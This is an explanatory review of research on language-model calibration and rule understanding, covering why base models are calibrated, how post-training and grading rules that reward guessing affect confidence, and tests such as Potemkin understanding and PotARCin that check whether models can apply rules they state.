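Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Base models are not trained to judge their own answers, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that those answers are often well calibrated, and proposed an explanation.

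Semantic confidence is how often a model's sampled answers to a question agree in meaning. If the model answers a question 50 times and 35 of the answers mean Paris, whether it wrote "Paris" or "It's Paris", its semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with 70% semantic confidence, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

The explanation starts with cross-entropy, the quantity that pre-training minimises. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text, so it is high when the text surprised the model. Suppose a base model has 70% semantic confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could scale down every version of its favoured answer, from a total of 70% to 60%, and scale up everything else from 30% to 40%. Its average loss would change by

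$$-\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right)\approx-0.023$$

The loss falls however the answers are worded. Once the model's confidence is 60%, further adjustments of this kind don't reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, in general, a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that pre-training produces any improvement that is easy to learn, which has been only partly proved. It also assumes that the adjustment is easy to learn, which is not obvious because a model writes one token at a time. To make "It's Paris" less likely, the model may have to change the probability of "It's", before any city has appeared. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone how likely it is to answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model with this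 information needs only a small extra calculation to make the adjustment, but they did not prove that the model will learn that calculation in training.

This condition concerns what the model will answer, not what is true. The leap-year model could correctly predict that it will wrongly call 2100 a leap year. The adjustments also treat all questions with the same confidence alike. If 95% of the questions about years in the training text concern ordinary years, the adjustments wouldn't reduce the loss of a model that uses the divide-by-4 shortcut with 95% confidence. Learning the century rule would reduce its loss, but the model can be calibrated without it.

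Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error had no clear relationship with their accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath's team had found that larger models were better calibrated, but on multiple-choice questions.

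The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration to hold on TruthfulQA, for example, which is a set of questions about common misconceptions. These questions resemble the ones that matter most for testing understanding, because a misconception, like a wrong rule, produces wrong answers consistently.

### What post-training does

The standard example of lost calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pre-trained model's answer probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

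Later work suggests that the kind of post-training matters. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example responses, and a version then trained further on pairs of responses in which one was preferable to the other. The base model and the imitation-trained version, which both use cross-entropy loss, were fairly well calibrated, but the version trained on preferences was badly calibrated. They compared only one small family of models this way, but the wider set of post-trained models was also often miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

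A simple calculation shows why a reward for right answers can have this effect. Suppose a model gives answer A on 60% of its attempts and answer B on the other 40%, and these are also the chances that each answer is right. If training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's expected reward is

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$$

Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time, and A has a 60% chance of being right. Always answering A would give an expected reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards doing that. Its most common answer is still A, which is still 60% likely to be right, but its semantic confidence has risen from 60% to 100%. The model is now badly calibrated, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

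In practice the collapse is rarely complete. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) found that chat models' answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted which answers were right. Post-training can damage calibration while leaving some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and an evaluator who reports only ECE would miss this. Post-training also doesn't always lead to overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

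### Rewarding honest confidence

If a reward for right answers alone encourages overconfidence, developers can change the reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had a model state its confidence $p$ with each answer. With $v=1$ for a right answer and $v=0$ for a wrong one, one of their rewards is

$$R=v-(p-v)^2=2pv-p^2$$

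The first term rewards being right, and the second is the Brier penalty for misjudging it. If the answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$2pq-p^2=q^2-(p-q)^2$$

The model cannot do better than to state $p=q$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
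| 100% | 0.20 |

The correctness term is needed because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would incur an average penalty of 0.24. With the correctness term, the wrong answer earns 0 and the 60% answer earns 0.36 on average. An answer with probability $q$ of being right earns at most $q^2$ on average, so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

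Wu and colleagues derived this reward by imagining users who tolerate different amounts of risk. A user with threshold $t$ wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least $t$. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns $2t-1$, so that abstention is worth more to a cautious user. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^p(2v-1)\,dt+\int_p^1(2t-1)\,dt=2pv-p^2$$

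If most of the imagined users are either very cautious or very tolerant of risk, the average becomes a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. To test it, they let the threshold vary and measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could abstain, compared with when it had to answer everything. For a model that answers whenever its confidence reaches the threshold, their measure works out to

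$$\log\frac{\text{average confidence in right answers}}{\text{average confidence in wrong answers}}$$

The measure was 0.806 for the small model on a difficult set of competition problems and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the small model's confidence was about 2.2 times as high on its right answers as on its wrong ones, while GPT-5's was only about 1.2 times as high. The small model was therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it did not necessarily make fewer mistakes, because the measure compares each model with its own starting point.

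Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, without further training. Its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of 2025, although its accuracy was much lower. The researchers conclude that a model can learn to judge uncertainty separately from the subject matter and apply that skill to new subjects.

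The SimpleQA result supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows that models can be equally well calibrated despite knowing very different amounts. But training that simply made the model less confident on every question could also produce a low calibration error on hard questions. Evidence of a transferable skill would need to show discrimination on the new questions. Yax and colleagues, who did look at individual questions, found that the signal that carried over to new subjects mostly reflected consistency.

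Confidence can also come from a separate network called a critic, which some methods train alongside the model to predict the reward each response will earn. Wu and colleagues found that the critic's prediction was competitive with the model's own stated confidence. This is useful to developers, but a critic, like a probe, learns from many marked answers.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering can raise accuracy while worsening calibration. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they wrote out a chain of thought first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but often only a modest majority of attempts gave it. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make different mistakes, the semantic confidence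 (the share of attempts that give the most common answer) is 60%, while the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%.

The theory predicts this loss of calibration. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues write that a model that reasons cannot predict its final answer before it has finished reasoning. To test this, they trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's answers. The more accurately the add-on predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model was. The test used one family of models and one set of grade-school problems, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere.

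Part of the underconfidence comes from how accuracy is defined. Semantic calibration compares confidence with the accuracy of the model's most common answer, and by that definition the 50 answers in the example above show serious underconfidence. Capability calibration compares confidence with the model's expected accuracy on one attempt, which is 60% in the example, so the same answers show no underconfidence.

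Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder competition problems. This looks like the hard-easy effect again. A study using only one level of difficulty could therefore find either underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on the level.

The evidence on stated confidence is also mixed. Reasoning models did better than chat models in Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, though memorised tables may explain some of this. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models gave false answers with high confidence and reinforced their errors when they reflected on them, but they also cite studies in which prompting models to reflect made their stated uncertainty more faithful.

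These findings may differ because reasoning can expose a random slip, such as a mistake in long division, but not a wrong rule. The leap-year model would check its answer for 2100 by dividing by 4 again, get the same 525, and become more confident in the wrong answer. None of these studies separates the two kinds of mistake, so this explanation is a guess.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Scoring rules affect confidence too, because developers train models to do well on the tests that others use to judge them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* summarises a paper in which Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argue that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's example is a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

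Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 1% chance of being right then expects 0.01 points from guessing and nothing from "I don't know", so guessing is always the better policy. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and abstaining costs nothing, a model with confidence $p$ should answer only if

$$p-(1-p)k>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

An evaluator who wants answers only above a confidence of $t$ should set the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. If a model has 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

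Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. This open rubric makes a refusal easier to interpret. Under a hidden rubric, a model that abstains at 70% confidence might be too cautious, or it might be responding as if the penalty were high.

The choice of penalty can decide which model looks better. Suppose the leap-year model takes its test of 100 years, with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones. A second model uses the full rule and is right whenever it answers, but it is overcautious and abstains on 40 of the years. Their total scores are:

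| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Shortcut, never abstains | Full rule, abstains on 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 95 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 90 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | 50 | 60 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 60 |

Only the second model has the rule, and it scores higher than the first only when the penalty for mistakes is high. Even then, the score doesn't show why. A third model that used the shortcut but happened to abstain on century years would score 95 points, more than the second model at every penalty.

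Stating the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. Wu and colleagues first trained their small model with a random threshold in each prompt and the matching penalty in the reward. The model learned to abstain more, but the threshold had little effect on when it did so. It abstained too often when mistakes carried no penalty and was still overconfident when the prompt required near-certainty. They therefore switched to having the model state its confidence, so that a user could apply any threshold afterwards. Qwen2.5-VL was similarly bad at applying a stated threshold in the contrast task.

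### When accuracy and abstention disagree

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The company reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
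- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it does not answer correctly, which include refusals and partial answers.
- The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

If $a$ is accuracy and $h$ is the hallucination rate, the net score is $100\,(a-h(1-a))$. Because a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises the expected score at any confidence above 50%.

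Two models from September 2026 show how much the net score can hide. The first three columns of figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Score if a wrong answer cost 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 43 | about 19% | about 6 |
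| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 42 | about 8% | about 28 |

GPT-6 Astra answered more questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon was much more likely to abstain when it didn't have the answer. With a one-point penalty for each mistake, their scores are almost equal. Astra would be clearly ahead with no penalty, but a three-point penalty would give Argon a clear lead.

The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the new set, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between these figures means that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy and has a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So when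 the two most accurate models don't get a question right, they usually give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

The ranking by hallucination rate is quite different. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. A model can get a low rate by refusing most questions, and a rate of zero by refusing all of them.

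The hallucination rate also compares models on different questions. Fable's rate depends on the fifth of the questions that it fails, which are probably the hardest and most misleading, while a small model's rate also covers many easier ones. The choice of questions can greatly change the rate. Artificial Analysis gives Argon 4% on the new set and 15% on the old one.

None of the three figures measures calibration, because the test records whether a model answers, not how confident it is. Two models could be equally well calibrated but have very different hallucination rates if one abstains below 90% confidence and the other below 50%. An evaluator would need a model's confidence on every question, including the ones it declines, to separate its knowledge of its limits from its willingness to guess.

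## Testing whether a model can use what it explains

A model with well-calibrated confidence may still be using a shortcut, as the leap-year model does. An evaluator can look for the rule more directly by asking the model to explain it and then setting tasks that need it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model to state the rule, in words or as a short computer program.
2. Mark the statement, and go on only if it is correct.
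3. Set several tasks that use the rule in different ways, each in a new conversation.

For leap years, the tasks might be these:

| Task | Question | Correct answer | Answer from the divide-by-4 shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Is 2100 a leap year? | No | Yes |
| Generate | Name a year that is divisible by 4 but is not a leap year. | 1900, for example | There is none |
| Edit | Change one digit of 2100 to make it a leap year. | 2104, for example | No change needed |
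| Invert | Two consecutive leap years are eight years apart. Which year is halfway between them? | 1900, for example | There is none |

The leap-year model states the rule perfectly but fails all four tasks. The new conversations matter because a model with its own statement still in context only has to follow written instructions, not come up with the rule itself.

### Why a few exam questions are enough for people

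Teachers rarely set this many tasks on one rule, because a few good questions usually show whether a pupil has grasped it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain formally why a few questions are enough for people but may not be for models.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. People can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Call the set of interpretations that people can have $\mathcal{F}_h$. A keystone is a set of questions $S$, none of which could be left out, such that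 for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all}\ x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Suppose people misunderstand leap years in only two ways. Some think that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, and others think that century years never are. The years 2000 and 2100 are then a keystone, because each mistaken view gets one of them wrong:

| Interpretation | 2000 | 2100 | 2200 |
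| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct rule | Leap | Not leap | Not leap |
| Every year divisible by 4 | Leap | Leap (wrong) | Leap (wrong) |
| Never a century year | Not leap (wrong) | Not leap | Not leap |
| Divisible by 4, with 2100 memorised as an exception | Leap | Not leap | Leap (wrong) |

The last row shows a mistake that no person in this example makes, but a model might, since 2100 is a common example in texts about leap years. The model would pass the exam and still call 2200 a leap year. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, and call each question that such a model gets wrong a potemkin.

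Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that models can have. Keystones are valid tests for models when $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$, or under the slightly weaker condition that every way a model can misunderstand a concept is also a way that people misunderstand it.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish which questions are keystones. Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their keystone. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that students often memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept but can't use it would be failing in a familiar human way.

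### The scores from 2025

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave them three kinds of task:

- Classification: deciding whether something is an example of the concept.
- Generation: producing an example under extra conditions, such as a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy.
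- Editing: changing something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

The potemkin rate measures how often a model gets these tasks wrong for concepts it has defined correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure isn't the share of wrong answers. Guessing gets half of such questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 equal to guessing. The raw accuracy is

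$$1-\frac{0.55}{2}=0.725$$

The generation and editing figures are not doubled, so accuracy was 60% on both. The LessWrong critic reasonably complains that the doubling makes the results harder to read, but then halves all three columns, which makes accuracy on generation and editing look much higher than it was.

Some of the marking is open to dispute. For the psychological biases, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and their answers were marked against the majority view of three psychologists. A model could lose marks for siding with the minority in a debatable case.

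Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. The models that passed it did only modestly better afterwards. But the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model with 95% accuracy and independent errors would get all ten right only about 60% of the time, so this criterion makes occasional slips look like a serious failure of understanding.

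Another test measured whether models were consistent with themselves. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate query, had to say which it was. With the doubling undone, models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. All of these scores are best treated as historical, because the models are several generations old and the newer kind of model was already far more consistent.

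### Five uses of one rule

In *PotARCin* (September 2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell applied the same idea to newer models and to rules that have no textbook definition. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid. In one puzzle, every row of a 3×3 grid contains a grey cell, and the position of that cell determines what colour the whole row becomes.

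The standard test only asks for the output that goes with a new input. Beger and colleagues added five other uses of the same rule:

- Definition: write a Python program that carries out the rule on any suitable grid.
- Classification: decide whether each of five new pairs follows the rule. The model passes only if all five judgments are right.
- Constrained generation: invent a new pair that follows the rule.
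- Editing: repair a faulty pair, changing no more than 70% of the cells in either grid.
- Inversion: given an output grid, find an input that would produce it.

The model starts each task in a new conversation, where it sees the original examples again. Marking is automatic. Each puzzle has one program that generates new examples and another, the verifier, that applies the true rule to any input the model proposes.

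The faulty pairs were produced in several ways, such as by recolouring part of a correct grid or running a damaged version of the verifier. The hardest to spot were usually mistakes people had made while attempting the puzzle. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of these as correct and MiniMax M2.5 accepted 31%. People's mistakes often come from a similar but wrong reading of the rule, so they are a better test of whether a model has understood the rule exactly.

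Five models made two attempts at each of 400 public puzzles and 50 new ones the team made by hand. The table gives the percentages they passed. The averages of the five uses are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Standard test | Average of the five uses | All five uses | All five, if independent | Standard test, new puzzles | All five, new puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
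| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 83.4 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 79.3 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 61.8 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |

On the public puzzles, models scored 25 to 52 percentage points lower than on the standard test when a puzzle counted only if the model passed it in all five ways. The ranking also changed. Gemini and Claude were almost level on the standard test, but Gemini was about 21 points ahead when all five were required. Kimi had the lowest standard score but did about as well as Claude when all five were required.

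On the new puzzles, no model passed all five uses more than 8% of the time. One likely reason is that the new puzzles were unfamiliar, since developers are known to have trained some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on the public ones. But the team also thinks the new puzzles are harder, and the scores don't separate the two effects. Writing the program was the hardest use, with success rates of 6% to 25%. In classification, Gemini scored 19%, barely above the 16% a model would get by calling every pair faulty.

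### Whether five tests are simply harder than one

A drop of this kind could be mostly arithmetic. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59$$

It would lose 31 points without being any worse at the extra tasks than at the original one.

Beger and colleagues checked this by multiplying each model's five success rates together, which gives the "if independent" column above. On the public puzzles, every model scored 7 to 19 points higher than that figure. Passes therefore tend to cluster on the same puzzles, as we would expect if a model that has worked out a rule can often use it in several ways. But this control doesn't show that the drop is more than the arithmetic effect of requiring a model to pass all five tests, because the drop is smaller than independent tests would have produced.

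The averages also show that most of the main reported drop comes from requiring all five passes at once. On average, four of the models did 3 to 11 points worse on a single use than on the standard test, and Kimi did nearly 10 points better. Generation and inversion may be easier than they look, because models often gave the simplest valid example they could.

That demand is still fair if the claim is that the model has the rule, since someone who has it should be able to use it in all five ways. If the same grasp of the rule decided every result, a model could pass all five uses about as often as it passed its hardest one, which for GPT-5.4 is 73.6% of the time. If the results were fully independent, GPT-5.4 would pass all five 34.0% of the time. Its actual rate is 46.6%, about a third of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. The other models range from a fifth to a half of the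 way. So a model's success with one use of a rule is some evidence that it can manage the others, but much weaker evidence than teachers assume it is with pupils.

In their other control, the team checked whether five different tests find more failures than five repeats of one test. They took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had originally passed on all five tests and repeated every test ten times. Five different tests found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five repeats of a single test found one in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5 points), but it depends almost entirely on constrained generation, the noisiest of the five tests. Beger and colleagues report in a footnote that the figures without it are 15.0% and 14.4%.

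Much of the failure therefore looks like inconsistency, and would show up in any one kind of test if an evaluator repeated it enough. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. When the team drew ten fresh sets of questions for each of the 20 puzzles, the model failed at least one set for 15 puzzles. Only the programs it had written kept passing, however many new grids the team tried.

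### Contradicting a program the model wrote correctly

If a model has written a correct program for a rule, an evaluator can test the model more sharply by running that program and checking whether the model's other answers agree with it. Beger and colleagues did this wherever the program solved the puzzle's original examples and its test grid. On the public puzzles, the programs agreed with 99.1% of the model's correct answers in classification, generation and inversion, but with only 21.1% of its wrong ones. On the new puzzles, the figures were 94.0% and 17.1%.

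The low figures are less surprising than they look. A program that is entirely correct will disagree with nearly every wrong answer, because the answer is wrong. What matters more is how often a model that has written a correct program goes on to contradict it. The published counts, pooled over the five models, give these rates:

| Use | Wrong answers, public puzzles | Contradict the model's own program | Wrong answers, new puzzles | Contradict the model's own program |
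| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification (single judgments) | 7% | 7% | 19% | 17% |
| Constrained generation | 16% | 10% | 40% | 29% |
| Inversion | 10% | 5% | 30% | 23% |

Models mostly follow a rule they have coded correctly when the puzzle is familiar, but on new puzzles they contradict it 17% to 29% of the time, depending on how they are asked to use it. The generation and inversion rates for new puzzles come from only 128 answers each.

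Beger and colleagues describe these cases as models failing to apply a rule that they have correctly formalised. Another explanation is that the model worked out the rule correctly when it wrote the program and incorrectly when it answered the other question. The two tasks were in separate conversations, so the model didn't have its program to refer to, whereas a person who had solved the puzzle would normally remember the solution. Giving the model its own program before the other tasks would show which explanation is right. If the contradictions disappeared, the model's difficulty would be in finding the rule again rather than in applying it.

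Some answers marked wrong may also be defensible, because a few example grids often fit more than one rule. In the puzzle with the grey cells, for instance, another research team's program extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This fits the examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on that team's broader versions of the puzzles, accuracy fell to about 3%. They therefore kept their own test grids close to the original examples, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

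### Reasoning effort and the missing human baseline

The scores also depend on how much the models reason before answering. To save money, Beger and colleagues generally used low reasoning settings, with a budget of 120,000 tokens for Claude. When they ran Claude on the public puzzles without reasoning, the share of them it passed in all five ways fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. Its editing score fell most, from 88.2% to 65.5%, and its classification score least, from 71.5% to 62.0%. More reasoning might raise the scores further, but the team didn't test high settings. On the new puzzles, Claude used about twice as many tokens as Gemini or GPT-5.4, so its lead there may partly come from extra computation.

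Developers have since released stronger models, and the scores on public puzzles are especially likely to become outdated quickly. The method should stay useful longer because the programs that generate the examples can keep producing new ones.

A more serious gap is that nobody knows how well people would do. The team showed each new puzzle to at least one colleague who hadn't designed it, and usually to two or three. They allowed several guesses and kept the puzzle if at least one colleague found the right output. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but it doesn't show how well they would handle the other uses of the rule. Many people who see the rule at once could not write a Python program for it. People also make mistakes on the standard test, and an existing collection of human attempts contains wrong outputs for 374 of the 400 public puzzles.

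The study by Mancoridis and colleagues also lacks a human comparison. They answer the worry that people might fail their tasks too by giving examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. That is plausible when the mistake is writing a poem that doesn't rhyme. But the keystone argument is about whether models misunderstand in ways that people don't, and settling that would require asking people and models to write the same definitions and do the same tasks.

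### Right actions with wrong explanations

A model can also succeed at a task while explaining it incorrectly. Chacón Sartori (2026) looked for both this mismatch and the reverse in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, a philosophical paper with experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 worked on two practical problems in rounds. In each round, it read measurements, explained what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

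In the first problem, the model tried to make ten small programs run faster by giving instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code. It had only rough indicators of what the processor was doing, such as how often data was missing from fast memory. In the second, it tuned the training settings of a small image classifier and had direct measures, such as the error after each round.

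An action counted as successful if performance improved. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it pointed to changed as predicted.

| Problem | Successful actions | Correct explanations | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler instructions | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

If the two rates in each row cover the same decisions, at least 31% of the compiler decisions worked despite a wrong explanation, and at least 30% of the training decisions failed despite a correct one. In one compiler case, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses. The program became about 1% faster, but the cache miss rate hardly changed. In one training case, the model correctly attributed unstable training to a new optimiser, but its fix raised the error from 0.77 to 1.17.

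The change from +31 to −30 is a swing of 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.1 to 91.3. We can therefore be much more confident that the two problems differ than about how much they differ. Another reason for doubt is that when Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could see in an additional experiment, the average success rate of its compiler actions was between 20% and 33%, compared with 72% in the main result. Chacón Sartori doesn't explain the discrepancy.

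Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much the model can observe. With poor measurements, it relies on well-known compiler tricks, which often work for reasons the measurements don't show. With good measurements, it can identify the problem but still has to choose among many possible remedies. The paper acknowledges that the two problems also differ in other ways, including the number of options (12 versus 24) and how much established advice exists about them. The scoring of explanations is also crude, because a correct explanation fails if no available measurement captures the effect, which is most likely in the compiler problem.

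People show both mismatches too. Doctors can diagnose diseases they can't cure, and craftspeople do things well that they explain badly. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that a good explanation and a good result measure the same ability. Chacón Sartori also proposes requiring that the model act as it does because of its explanation, a connection philosophers call the basing relation. This requirement is close to faithfulness, and success rates alone can't show whether a model meets it.

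### Whether the gap is built into the architecture

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that models can explain rules they can't use because of how language models work, not because of a temporary flaw, and calls the condition "computational split-brain syndrome". In Zhang's opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it gave a correct method and illustrated it with the same two numbers, this time getting them right.

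The argument has three parts:

- A model learns one general representation of "9.11" from texts about numbers, software versions and the attacks of 11 September, so it has trouble treating it purely as a number.
- The parts of the network that must produce a result such as 43 × 78 can't multiply exactly, so training fills them with memorised patterns.
- Training to predict the next token treats "how to multiply" and "43 × 78 = 3354" as two unrelated kinds of text, so nothing connects the method to the calculation.

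Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an explanation of the method, an equation and a sentence about a practical situation. In the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, the explanations formed one group, while the equations and practical sentences lay closer together.

This is weak evidence that the model uses different knowledge to explain a method and to carry it out. Explanations share words such as "first" and "then", while equations share symbols, so a model would probably separate them even if it used the same knowledge for both. To show that the method can't guide the calculation, a researcher would have to change the hidden states that carry the method and find that the calculation stays the same.

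Part of Zhang's theoretical argument is also mistaken. Multiplying whole numbers is a standard example of a problem in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Zhang places it outside that class and concludes that a transformer can't do it in one pass. Because of this error, the argument doesn't show that models have no alternative to memorising patterns. Zhang could still be right that they mostly memorise, since multiplication being in TC⁰ doesn't prove that training leads a model to a general method.

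Not all of the other examples still hold. One is the Alice puzzle, which asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four sisters and one brother. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus often failed to give the correct answer, five, but Zhang acknowledges that reasoning models solve it. Another is the "reversal curse". GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but answered the reverse questions, which name the parent and ask for the child, only 33% of the time. This is a failure to retrieve a fact from the other direction, which is different from stating a rule and not following it.

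Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Zhang's examples on the leading models of late 2026. The closest check is PotARCin. When its five models had written a correct program for a public puzzle, they also got 93% of classification judgments, 84% of generated pairs and 90% of inversions right. These results are hard to reconcile with a general inability to carry out what they can state. They don't refute Zhang's narrower claim, which excludes models that use tools or write out their reasoning. But Zhang also predicts that the split will persist in reasoning models, and the better these models do, the less that prediction explains. Understanding in the functional sense doesn't depend on whether a model applies a rule in one step or writes out the steps.

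A less drastic explanation is that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. *BrainBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The model has the information that the car must be there to be washed, but it recommends walking because people usually walk short distances. Average accuracy on questions with this kind of unstated physical constraint was 40%.

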